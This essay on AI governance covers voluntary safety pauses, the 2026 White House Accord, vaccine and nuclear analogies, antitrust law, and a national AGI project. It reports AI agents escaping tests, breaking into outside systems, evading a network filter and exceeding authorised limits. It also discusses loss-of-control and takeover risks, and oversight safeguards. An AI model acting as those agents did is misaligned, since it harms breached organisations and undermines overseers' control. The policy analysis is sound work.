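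I think competition explains the change to the pause pledge better than state pressure does, even though Hegseth gave Anthropic his deadline over the military use of Claude on the day version 3.0 took effect. The Pentagon wanted to remove limits on how it could use a model, while the pledge limited what Anthropic could train. Anthropic also refused the Pentagon's terms two days later, which would be unlikely if it were giving up its safety rules to please the government. The exception for competitors was already in the policy before the deadline. The state may have contributed indirectly, since a company has less reason to keep a burdensome promise alone when its government shows no interest in binding its rivals.

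### The pauses of summer and autumn 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI both paused some of their work within six months after the newsletter Transformer reported Anthropic's change under the headline "The end of voluntary pauses".

OpenAI acted first, after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. On 18 August it announced that it had stopped, for two weeks, the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks by trial and error and receives rewards for success. OpenAI's September post *Path to Astra* adds that the company kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) counts four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models reached the internet from a test and entered other organisations' systems without permission. In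 its 31 August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic announced that it had halted cyber tests by outsiders and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

On 20 September an OpenAI agent in training got past a network filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI ended that training run, then paused all other training and testing of its most capable models, along with any use of them with tools. The Press Trust of India linked the pause to the agent's escape, while the Associated Press linked it to earlier cases in which agents had probed American government websites. On 28 September OpenAI also halted the release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters reported that in internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

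| Date (2026) | Company | What it held back | Trigger | Coordinated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Some training for two weeks, and its largest planned run | Hugging Face break-in | No |
| August | Anthropic | Outside cyber tests and riskier training, for several weeks | Breaches during tests | No |
| September | OpenAI | Training, testing and tool use of its top models | Reports differ: a network escape or probes of government sites | No |
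| September | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Results of internal tests | No |

Incidents caused most of this restraint. Each pause followed a failure and covered the kind of work in which that failure had occurred. Warnings alone had done less. Basu cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began breaking into outside systems.

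The companies also had to consider their investors. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, postponed the company's stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions", and Anthropic warned in its prospectus of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". No government is reported to have ordered any of the pauses, though federal interest in the incidents may have made delay more attractive.

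These pauses are only limited evidence that firms will put safety ahead of self-interest. An agent that attacks other companies is an immediate legal and commercial problem for its developer, so a purely self-interested firm would also stop to fix it. It would have much less reason to wait if the danger stayed hidden or fell mostly on people outside the company. Still, OpenAI gave up a planned release because of test results, before the model had harmed any customer. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Altman told CNBC the next day that the company was "pacing our progress, which includes sometimes not training a model".

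### Attempts to slow down together

Employees also argued for restraint in a letter titled *Pacing the Frontier*. Staff cannot decide how fast a company develops AI, but they can embarrass it or resign. One Anthropic researcher resigned in September, warning that the technology "could kill us all by the end of the decade", according to Common Dreams' *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'* (2026).

On 12 September Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposing that outside evaluators work inside each frontier developer, that the companies coordinate how fast they advance, and that governments cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed itself only to the evaluators, the one proposal a company can carry out alone. The news agency ANI reported that Altman agreed the industry needed to pace the frontier and promised that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators. Elon Musk,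 the founder of xAI, wrote that "Dario is right" but did not commit xAI to any of the proposals.

Anthropic and OpenAI made similar but separate promises. Neither agreed to a pace of development, and either can withdraw without breaking an agreement with the other. The promises could still make a later agreement easier, provided the evaluators are allowed to tell each company something about its rival's progress.

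Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, disagreed with the call for coordination. According to an ETV Bharat report of 15 September, he implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down, and pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns. His example shows that a company can hold back a model without an agreement, but it does not resolve Amodei's concern that companies will do so less often, or for less time, when they expect competitors to carry on.

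Trump also opposed the idea. Eastland (2026) reported in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that he rebuked Amodei on social media. Companies that wanted a coordinated slowdown therefore lacked the support of a major rival and of the US president. They also had to consider competition law, which restricts agreements between rivals.

### The White House Accord

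Two and a half weeks after Amodei's essay, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the Accord. Its four layers are internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor and a board committee, which must make sure the company fixes any problems. The controls cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". Mascellino connects that last phrase with the incidents that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had disclosed. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set common standards.

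The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces much of the Accord's text, including the companies' commitment to take these steps whether or not the law requires them. The signatories also wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". They named no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. They set no penalties, no limit on speed and no level of danger at which a company must stop. The Accord is weaker than the Seoul text on that last point, but clearer about who should check a company's safeguards.

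Wang and colleagues had recommended that future commitments be precise, fit the companies that sign them, and let the public verify compliance. The Accord partly fits its signatories, because it concerns companies that train and deploy frontier models, but it is imprecise. It also does not require companies to publish auditors' findings, so researchers who repeat Wang and colleagues' study in 2028 could again find that a company had said too little to show whether its audits were excellent or useless.

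The Accord probably had several causes. The incidents had alarmed the public, and Eastland cites a poll, taken before the November elections, in which more than seven in ten voters preferred candidates who backed stricter AI rules. The companies contributed the main idea, independent evaluation, to which Anthropic, OpenAI and others had already committed. The administration had distrusted independent evaluators because many had ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to calculate how to do the most good and whose supporters often favour slower AI development. David Sacks had dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience". The companies seem to have influenced the government's position on independent evaluation more than the government influenced theirs.

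The Accord became more concrete on 3 December, when members of the Super Intelligence Force met the signatories. The News International's *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026) describes the purpose of the meeting as setting safety deadlines. CNA carried the White House's account of what the companies agreed:

| Deadline | Step |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
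| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

The White House said the companies "will aim to" take the last step, which is looser wording than it used for the other steps. The timetable sets a date for hiring an auditor but none for finishing an audit, so a company could meet every deadline and still not know by February whether its safeguards work.

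### Whether the state strengthened the regime or absorbed it

The state arguably strengthened the regime, first by bringing in more companies. In mid-September, Anthropic and OpenAI had pledged to admit evaluators, while Zuckerberg was arguing against a common slowdown. By the end of the month, the leaders of Meta, xAI, Google and Nvidia had also signed up to outside assessment, and Zuckerberg was calling the layers of audits "a significant positive step". The White House could bring them together because each wanted good relations with it and none had to go first. It then set dates, which the Biden administration had not done for the 2023 commitments. The Accord also left companies free to do more, and gave those that favour audits some protection from the charge that audits are unpatriotic or ideological.

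The opposing case is that the state took over the discussion and removed its most important subject, speed, which the industry had been arguing about earlier in September. The morning before he signed the Accord, Trump promised that he would "never stifle" the technology, and the text he signed made each company responsible for its own safety. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that Vice President Vance praised the preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. Amodei called the Accord only "a start", whereas in Basu's reading Sacks presented it as mission accomplished. Alex Pascal, of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told Rugaber and colleagues that only liability, regulation and a change in the dynamics of the race would reduce the harm. If the Accord persuades Congress that the problem is solved, it could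 leave the public less safe than it was before, when the situation was already unsatisfactory.

Secrecy also supports this view. In August the White House met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other leading companies about its unpublished rules for frontier models. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) described smaller developers as unhappy. According to the White House, the task force and the companies used the December meeting to jointly repeat the government's view that recent discoveries by AI companies do not pose "an immediate and widespread threat" to cryptography. The assessment may well be correct, but a company that later disagreed would have to contradict a statement made partly in its name.

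I think the state has modestly strengthened the voluntary regime so far. The companies still write their own safety policies, so the state has not taken the regime over. OpenAI halted a release the day before the signing, which shows that a company could still act on its own tests. Only auditing has improved, and the change adds least at Anthropic and OpenAI, which had already promised audits. The Accord does nothing about speed, as Gan's analysis also found.

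It is less clear that the administration prevented an agreement on speed. Meta was unwilling before the White House became involved, and Amodei's own company had dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. An accord with a speed limit would probably have lost Meta's signature as well as Trump's. The federal government could have overcome Meta's objection with a common rule, which would not require companies' consent, but Trump chose not to seek one. The Super Intelligence Force can still recommend such a rule in its report, due about two weeks after the Accord's last deadline.

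## Safety agreements in other state-backed industries: vaccines and nuclear power

Drug companies and nuclear power operators have made joint safety promises while depending on government money or protection from lawsuits. Most kept those promises, and their reasons help in judging whether AI companies would do the same.

### The vaccine makers' pledge of 2020

The American government paid for Covid-19 vaccines through Operation Warp Speed and also removed most of the manufacturers' legal risk. Under the Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness Act of 2005 (the PREP Act), the health secretary can declare an emergency during which people injured by a vaccine cannot sue its manufacturer, except for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury. Injured people can apply to a federal compensation fund, which has paid very few claims over Covid-19 vaccines. The 1976 swine flu law protected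 manufacturers less, because it let the government recover its costs from those that had been negligent.

By late summer President Trump was suggesting a vaccine might arrive around the 3 November election, and had accused Food and Drug Administration (FDA) officials of delaying trials to hurt him. Citeline's *Pharma Stands Up To Trump Pressure With COVID-19 Vaccines Science Pledge* reported that the timing of approval had become an election issue and was damaging public trust. According to Dyer's *Covid-19*, seven drug company heads published an open letter about political considerations, and a week later, on 8 September, nine chief executives signed a pledge.

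In 2020, nine companies developing COVID-19 vaccines promised to apply for approval or emergency authorisation only after a Phase 3 study, a large trial in volunteers, had shown that their vaccine was safe and effective. In the wording Pfizer published, the study also had to meet the requirements of expert regulators such as the FDA. Merck's *Biopharma Leaders Unite to Stand with Science* (2020) names the nine companies, all of which had some American public money or a partner that did.

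| Company | American money agreed before the pledge | First American authorisation |
|---|---|---|
| Moderna | About $2.5 billion for development and doses | 18 December 2020 |
| Sanofi and GSK, jointly | Up to $2.1 billion for development and doses | None |
| Pfizer and BioNTech, jointly | $1.95 billion for doses, payable only after authorisation | 11 December 2020 |
| Novavax | $1.6 billion for development and doses | July 2022 |
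| Johnson & Johnson | About $1.5 billion for development and doses | 27 February 2021 |
| AstraZeneca | Up to $1.2 billion for development and doses | None |
| Merck | $38 million for early development | None; Merck stopped in January 2021 |

The four vaccines that reached Americans had each been tested in a Phase 3 trial with about 30,000 volunteers or more. AstraZeneca's case is debatable because Britain authorised its vaccine in December 2020 on combined results from British and Brazilian trials, before the company's large American trial had finished. Some of the British volunteers had also received a half dose by mistake. Still, an expert regulator had accepted Phase 3 data, so AstraZeneca probably kept to the wording of the pledge. It also paused its trial when safety required it, and Law360's *Big Pharma CEOs Vow No Shortcuts On COVID-19 Vaccine* (2020) reports that news of the pause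 came hours after the pledge.

### Why the drug companies waited

American law allows emergency authorisation of a product that "may be effective", so the FDA could have accepted much less than a finished trial. It did so in March 2020 for hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug, and had to withdraw the authorisation in June. It set a higher standard for vaccines, saying in June that they should be at least 50 per cent effective and on 6 October that companies should have followed at least half of their volunteers for two months after the last dose. The White House had held up the two-month rule for about two weeks, and a biotechnology trade group had urged the government to publish it.

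The rule and the pledge visibly slowed Pfizer. The company had planned a first analysis after 32 infections among its volunteers, which might have produced a result before the election. It dropped that analysis in late October after talks with the FDA, and by the time it examined the data there were 94 infections. It announced success six days after the election and applied on 20 November, once it had the two months of safety data.

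The pledge's effect is hard to measure, because the FDA would probably have rejected an early application anyway. The pledge mattered most as a safeguard in case the FDA agreed to a lower standard. The companies signed it four weeks before the two-month rule appeared, when it was unclear whether the White House would get that lower standard, which would have helped the White House little if no company applied under it. Once the rule was in force, it bound every company equally, so none fell behind its competitors by waiting.

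The companies also had a strong commercial reason to be careful, even though the PREP Act removed nearly all their liability. Healthy people can refuse a vaccine, and distrust of one product could spread to the others. Russia approved its Sputnik V vaccine in August 2020 before any large trial, and later polls found that most Russians were unwilling to take it.

The state's support also depended on the regulator's permission. Pfizer would be paid for its doses only if the FDA authorised them, and the PREP Act protects only products that the FDA has approved, authorised or allowed into trials. A company that avoided the regulator would have lost both the sale and the legal protection. Moderna, which had taken substantial development money, and Pfizer, which had refused any, both waited for their trial data.

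### Nuclear liability before Three Mile Island

Nuclear operators had protection from liability for 22 years before they had a common safety body. A 1957 government study estimated that the worst reactor accident might kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion of property damage. Insurers would cover only $60 million per reactor, and companies were reluctant to build without more. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act that year, promising up to $500 million of public money on top of the insurance and capping total damages at the sum of the two. It intended the arrangement to last ten years but has repeatedly extended it, most recently to 2065.

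In 1975 Congress began to replace the public money with a shared pool. If an accident costs more than the operator's own insurance covers, every operator in the country must pay up to a fixed amount, now about $166 million, for each reactor it runs, whoever was at fault. The pool totals roughly $16 billion. It gives operators a financial reason to watch one another, but does less to discipline a careless operator, which would pay the same charge per reactor as a careful one.

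A careless operator still risks losing its reactor. The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, on 28 March 1979, destroyed a unit that had been in commercial service for three months, and the clean-up cost about $1 billion. A relief valve had stuck open, and the operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling water. Eighteen months earlier, operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had made the same mistake when the same kind of valve stuck open, but their reactor was at low power and was not damaged. An engineer at the reactors' manufacturer urged the company to warn its customers, but no warning reached Three Mile Island. Despite the shared pool, the industry had not set up a reliable way to pass on such lessons.

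### How nuclear operators police one another

The industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) later that year, on the recommendation of a panel appointed by President Jimmy Carter. INPO has 300 staff and about 60 people on loan from the industry, according to *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (Gallier, 2026). About every two years, an INPO team that includes engineers from other companies spends around two weeks at each plant watching people work, then rates the plant from 1 to 5. The ratings are not public, but INPO's head presents them to the industry's chief executives at a closed annual meeting. The head of a badly run plant therefore has to face people who would share the cost of an accident there.

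The operators also own a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited. INPO's *our Partners* lists the insurer's cover as property damage, decontamination and decommissioning, and the cost of interrupted electricity supply. The insurer considers INPO's ratings when setting premiums and requires its members to belong to INPO. Federal rules require operators to insure their plants, so INPO membership is legally voluntary but hard to avoid in practice. This helps explain why, as INPO reports, every organisation licensed to build or run a commercial nuclear plant in the United States has remained a member.

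Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, explains when an insurer can make a firm more careful despite covering the firm's accidents. The insurer has to monitor the firms it covers, charge risky ones more, and refuse cover to those that ignore its standards. Trout expects the benefit to be largest for catastrophic accidents that harm outsiders, because a firm's customers do little to punish it for those and managers tend to underestimate them. A mutual insurer has an advantage because the firms that own it pay for one another's losses.

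Peer pressure has not always been enough. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without a lasting improvement. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. Early in 1988, with the reactors still idle, INPO told the owner's board that the company's recovery plan was inadequate, and its two most senior executives left. The owner acted only after the regulator had stopped the plant from earning money.

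INPO and the NRC can also fail together. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant found that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. INPO had not caught the damage on its visits. The NRC had let the owner postpone an inspection by several weeks, and the agency's inspector general concluded that it did so partly to save the company money.

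### How much the nuclear record proves

American reactors improved greatly after 1979. In 1980 a typical reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns per year of operation, and by the late 1990s it had fewer than one. Reactors produced about 56 per cent of their maximum possible output in 1980 and have produced around 90 per cent since the early 2000s. Camacho (2026) notes in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* that the country has had no nuclear accident since INPO's founding.

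The lack of accidents since Three Mile Island is not conclusive evidence that American power reactors became safer. They had run for about 500 reactor-years before that accident and have run for more than 4,000 since. If the true accident rate had been one in 500 reactor-years and had not changed, the chance of no accident in 4,000 would be e^(-8), or about 0.03 per cent. But one accident is a poor basis for estimating a rate. If the rate was already one in 2,000, the chance would be e^(-2), or about 14 per cent, without any improvement. The fall in unplanned shutdowns is better evidence, because there were enough of them to measure a change in the rate.

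INPO is also one of several possible causes. After the accident, the NRC required better training and redesigned control rooms, and it stationed more inspectors at plants. From the late 1990s, many reactors passed to companies that specialised in running them and earned money only while the reactors ran. Some of the worst plants closed. Because every operator joined INPO, researchers have no non-members for comparison and cannot cleanly separate its effect from the NRC's.

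That may change. Camacho reports that several nuclear start-ups were unwilling to join INPO in the spring of 2026. In May 2025 Trump ordered the regulator, the NRC, to decide on new reactors within 18 months and to reconsider its radiation standards. Guerra and Khlaaf (2025) argue in *Fission for Algorithms* that the government is weakening nuclear regulation to supply power for AI. The government's push for speed could thus undermine one of the better examples of industry self-policing.

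The oil industry's attempt to copy INPO suggests that the model is hard to reproduce in other industries. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) reports that after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon spill, the head of the presidential inquiry considered recommending a similar body for offshore drilling, but only in addition to strong federal regulation. The inquiry wanted the body to be independent of the industry's lobbyists, but oil companies set up their safety centre inside their main trade association.

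### Why an agreement to slow down is legally risky

Nuclear operators could cooperate partly because they hardly competed. In 1979 an American electricity company usually had a monopoly in its own area, so it did not lose customers to another company when it closed a reactor for repairs. AI companies sell to the same customers, and courts and regulators are more suspicious of agreements between them.

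The Sherman Act, the main American competition law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms, an approach called the rule of reason. But they condemn a few kinds of agreement *per se*, without considering any justification, including deals between competitors to limit output. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, argues that a court could put a joint pause in this category, because the companies would be agreeing when not to develop or sell a product.

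Companies might not be able to defend the agreement on safety grounds even under the rule of reason. In 1978 an association of engineers argued before the Supreme Court that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court rejected the argument as a "frontal assault" on the basic policy of the Act. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI companies, given the scale of possible harm to outsiders. But a company's lawyers also have to consider years of litigation, state prosecutors, and private plaintiffs who can claim three times their losses.

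Felstead finds that a pause becomes legally riskier as it becomes more credible. If each company decides on its own to pause, there is no agreement to challenge in court. If each signs a separate contract with a common auditor, which tests models and triggers pauses, the arrangement is easier to defend than a formal agreement, but one company's failed test can still hold back another's product. A formal agreement with verification and penalties would be the most likely to last, but it would also give a plaintiff the best evidence. Fudenberg and Koh's model suggests that companies need to see and respond to each other's progress, so the legally safest pause may be the least able to survive competition.

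The vaccine pledge was also an agreement between competitors about when to enter a market. It carried much less legal risk because it tied the timing to regulators' requirements. AI companies have no equivalent regulator. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* suggests that a court would treat firms more favourably if they invested jointly in safety research but each set its own timetable, but that would not slow the race.

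### Agreements that the government sponsors

Section 708 of the Defense Production Act gives companies a defence against competition-law claims if they act under a voluntary agreement that the government has started. Mondaq's *Antitrust Exemptions For Competitor Collaborations In The Spotlight* describes the process. The president or an agency consults the industry and sponsors a draft. The attorney general, after consulting the head of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), must find that the agreement is necessary for a national defence objective and that nothing less restrictive would achieve it. The government normally publishes the text and has to report on it every year. Companies lose the defence if they go beyond the agreed terms or deliberately break competition law.

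The Federal Emergency Management Agency used section 708 in August 2020 to let companies coordinate the supply of medical goods during the pandemic. Trump has since authorised its use for nuclear fuel and, in June 2026, for munitions. The Justice Department (2026) says it will monitor the nuclear fuel agreement with the FTC and the Department of Energy. All three uses aim to increase production or distribution, whereas an agreement to slow AI development would have the opposite purpose. Such an agreement might still qualify if the president found that premature models threatened national defence, for example through attacks on critical infrastructure, but no published court decision has tested the section's limits.

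A section 708 agreement would also make companies depend on the government's view of safety. The president could decline to start one, or approve only terms that suited competition with China. The public notice and annual report would give outsiders more information than the confidential framework for vetting models does, although officials can close meetings on defence grounds.

### Proposals for an AI exemption in 2026

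The main proposals of 2026 took different approaches. On 23 July, Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, and two members of the House introduced the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, by lawyers who advised the sponsors, explains that the bill would protect companies that share information about six kinds of danger or jointly delay a model because of those dangers. They include help with biological weapons, the theft of models by China, and a serious loss of people's ability to oversee or disable AI.

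Companies planning a joint delay would have to notify the Justice Department first. In court, they would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and only to address a listed danger. The department could still ask a judge to stop a delay that was likely to make the danger worse. Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had at one point secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill. At the start of December, lawmakers were still arguing over what to include in that bill.

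Amodei asked in September for a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson replied within days that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that wanted both regulation and an exemption, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. He thought they were trying to keep out new competitors. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, made the same objection. Koenig (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that by October AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown.

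Others say that no exemption is necessary. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said his company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for weeks without one (NDTV Profit, *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*). Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports similar views from current and former enforcers, including Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under Biden. They are probably right about sharing test methods and warnings, but it is unclear whether they would say the same about an agreement on the speed of development, which most needs protection.

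| Legal route | Would it protect a joint slowdown? | Position for AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | No, it excludes limits on output | Open to joint research |
| New guidance from the Justice Department and FTC | Only partly, since private plaintiffs and states could still sue | Under consideration |
| Section 708 agreement | Possibly | Untested |
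| Schiff and Banks's bill | Yes, for the listed dangers | Before Congress |
| A law that requires every developer to pause | It would remove the need for an agreement | No such law |

*How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) favours changing the existing research law to cover short, reviewable pauses after specific safety failures. Such an exemption would permit companies to cooperate, but it would not give them a reason to do so or make them keep an agreement.

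### Whether AI firms meet the same conditions

AI companies share a reputation to some extent. After autonomous agents from a few of them broke into outside systems, the FTC opened an investigation of several. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice in November. But customers punish AI companies less directly than patients would punish vaccine makers. A person who distrusts a vaccine can refuse it, whereas someone whose hospital is attacked with an AI model may never have been the developer's customer.

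A shared reputation can even weaken each company's incentive to prevent accidents. Trout treats this as a collective action problem, because the firm that causes a disaster bears only part of the damage to the industry's reputation. Nuclear operators responded by inspecting one another. They also knew that a serious accident would destroy an expensive reactor. An AI developer, by contrast, would still have its model after an accident.

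Inspection in AI is at an early stage. Embedded evaluators could see as much as INPO's teams do. However, INPO's findings reach other companies' chief executives and affect the price of insurance, while the White House Accord's auditors report only within each company. AI companies would also be reluctant to let a rival's engineers watch them train a model. An independent body could rate each developer and tell the others only the rating, which would create peer pressure without revealing its methods.

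Trout proposes that governments require frontier developers to insure against catastrophes in a way that encourages a specialised or mutual insurer. He would not let a company meet the requirement through an insurer that it alone owned. He works for a company that insures AI, so he has a commercial interest in the idea, but the nuclear example supports it. AI risks would be harder to price than nuclear risks because they change with every new model, while nuclear insurers began with similar reactors and engineering studies of how they could fail.

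The condition AI companies most clearly lack is a regulator that can step in if voluntary agreements fail. The FDA could refuse a vaccine and the NRC could close a plant, under published rules that applied to every company. The June 2026 export directive against Anthropic showed that the American government can intervene, but the directive followed no published standard. The FRONTIER Act would fill part of this gap. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027 and have promised more oversight of AI, although Trump could veto a bill.

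Membership of the Frontier Model Forum is also incomplete. It does not include xAI or any start-up, according to Just Security. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, from Oxford's AI governance programme, cites nuclear power and aviation as evidence that bodies such as the Forum can reduce risk. But every nuclear operator belongs to INPO because it would struggle to insure its plant otherwise, while a developer that stays out of the Forum faces no comparable penalty.

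## One national project, and the rival abroad

AI companies that want to slow down together need an agreement, and American competition law makes one legally risky. A government could avoid the problem by merging the companies into a single national project, which would need no such agreement because it would have no domestic rivals. The project would also take over the companies' voluntary safety commitments, because the companies would no longer control the pace of development. Whether AI became safer would depend on how the project governed itself and on how other countries, especially China, reacted.

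### The case for merging

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) compares a single project with several competing ones. A merger would relieve American developers of the pressure to neglect safety to beat one another. Pooling their computing power might also speed up American development at first, which could allow a longer pause later. Spies would have fewer security systems to attack, and the project would have more money and government help to defend them.

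Separate projects also give people more chances to build something they cannot control. If each project had an independent 5 per cent chance of doing so, five projects would carry a combined risk of about 23 per cent. The real increase is probably smaller, because developers use similar methods and would tend to fail for the same reasons.

Barnett and Scher (2025) add in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that a government could slow or halt development more easily with fewer developers to coordinate. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that considers human extinction the default result of building superintelligence soon.

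Forethought doubts that these benefits are large. Regulation could restrain competing developers, and competition can push them to examine each other's models and publish safety research. The government could help several companies protect their model weights, whereas a single project might provoke earlier and more serious attacks. China might respond by merging its own developers, leaving the American lead no larger. A government that had justified the merger by the need to beat China would also find it politically harder to pause development at the decisive moment. This objection matters most, because the ability to pause is one of the main attractions of a single project.

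Some supporters think the government should plan a merger early because one will happen anyway. The rising cost of training favours fewer developers. But if advanced AI earned more than twice what it cost to develop, two developers could share the revenue and both make a profit. The government could also get much of the control it wants through contracts with several companies.

### Concentrated power and lost scrutiny

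Forethought's best guess, which it calls very uncertain, is that a merger would do more harm than good because it would give a few people too much power. A single project could keep its best models for itself, while competing developers have to sell theirs to keep up. It would also have no rivals with the expertise to expose misconduct, such as training a model to secretly serve one person's interests. And because the project would probably work closely with the president, the two would be less able to check each other. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers an extreme case where AI progress accelerates so much that the first project to build AGI effectively becomes a world government.

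The law could require the project to license its models to many companies, or limit the project to initial training and safety tests. But a monopoly would share its models only as long as somebody enforced the rule, while a company with competitors has to sell to survive.

Barnett and Scher are less confident that several private developers would keep power dispersed, since AI could produce great inequality anyway and one company could still try to seize power. Even so, they reject a national project. They rate the risks of four scenarios as follows.

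| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting bad government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internationally coordinated halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| American national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Private development, lightly regulated | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Mutual threats of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

These ratings are judgements, and much of the disagreement between the two groups comes from their estimates of how hard advanced AI will be to control. Forethought puts the chance of catastrophe from AI with unintended goals below 10 per cent, so it gives more weight to the danger of tyranny. If MIRI is right, neither one project nor several would be safe, and the main advantage of a merger would be that the government had only one project to stop.

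Barnett and Scher also list seven ways a national project could fail. It could lose its lead, let terrorists obtain its technology, start a war, reach the limits of its hardware or methods, lose control of its AI, fail to turn the AI into a decisive advantage, or end in abuse of power or political paralysis. Some of these failures would be far worse than reaching a hardware limit, which might mainly waste money. But the project has to avoid all seven to succeed. If it had an independent 90 per cent chance of avoiding each, its chance of success would be only 48 per cent.

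### Safeguards inside a national project

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* proposes seven safeguards in case the government merges the developers, but takes no position on whether it should.

| Safeguard | How it would work | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting and dissent | Technical teams report at set times, after set increases in computing power, and when a model shows a listed ability; a panel settles safety disputes | Staff may fear retaliation |
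| Power to pause | Any technical employee can stop a training run | Someone could use it for sabotage |
| Safety board | Civilian experts can block training or internal use of a model | Needs an act of Congress and agreement on who counts as an expert |
| Audit and risk monitoring | One team checks safety work, while another estimates the danger | No reliable method for estimating it |
| Intelligence and crisis planning | A separate office tracks China's progress and prepares for threats or theft | Secret intelligence may be wrong |
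| Verification research | A national laboratory develops ways to check international limits on AI | New hardware could take years |
| Limits on automated research | The board sets how much authority AI researchers may have | Faster research needs much more human oversight |

An employee who wanted to stop a training run would contact one designated person. That person would not interact with the model while on duty, so the model could not persuade them to let the run continue. The employee might have to justify the pause to the audit and risk teams within an hour, and the board would make the final decision. To resume the run, the technical team would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the next step is safe enough, and a supermajority of the board would have to accept it.

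Toyota gives its factory workers a similar power to stop the production line, but its managers do not have to weigh each stoppage against the fear that a hostile state will overtake them. The proposal therefore relies heavily on the board, which would have legal authority over technical safety and the same access to information as the project's contractors. The Manhattan Project had no such board. Its Interim Committee of 1945 only advised the president, and the scientists who advised the committee were not full members.

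Even a board with legal powers would be under pressure. The president would probably nominate its members, and *Safety Features* admits that fear of falling behind could affect how much risk they accept. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has binding powers, let the Davis-Besse nuclear plant postpone an inspection partly to save its owner money. A board that delayed a project meant to win a military contest would face much stronger objections.

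More basically, nobody may be able to write a sound safety case for a model far more capable than today's. *Safety Features* concludes that the project would therefore probably have to pause, and that its leaders should prepare to abandon the goal of building AGI quickly. The safeguards would then keep the government from achieving its purpose in creating the project, and officials would have good reason to redefine what counted as safe enough. They would find it harder to do so quietly if Congress had fixed the thresholds in advance and a committee with security clearance could see how the board voted.

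The project could at least apply one set of thresholds to all American frontier development, but a common rule for private developers would do the same without a merger.

### The Manhattan Trap

The usual argument for a national project is that China will otherwise build superintelligence first. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that this reasoning is self-defeating, because anyone who accepts its assumptions should regard the race as extremely dangerous to the country taking part. They do not claim that the assumptions are true.

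One assumption is that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. For that, military power would have to increase so suddenly that rivals could not catch up, and the new weapons would have to defeat a nuclear power's ability to retaliate. A supporter of racing could reply that the United States might want a smaller advantage, for example in cyberweapons, that left nuclear deterrence intact. This is a good reason to compete, but it weakens the case for urgency, because a country that could survive coming second can spend more time on safety.

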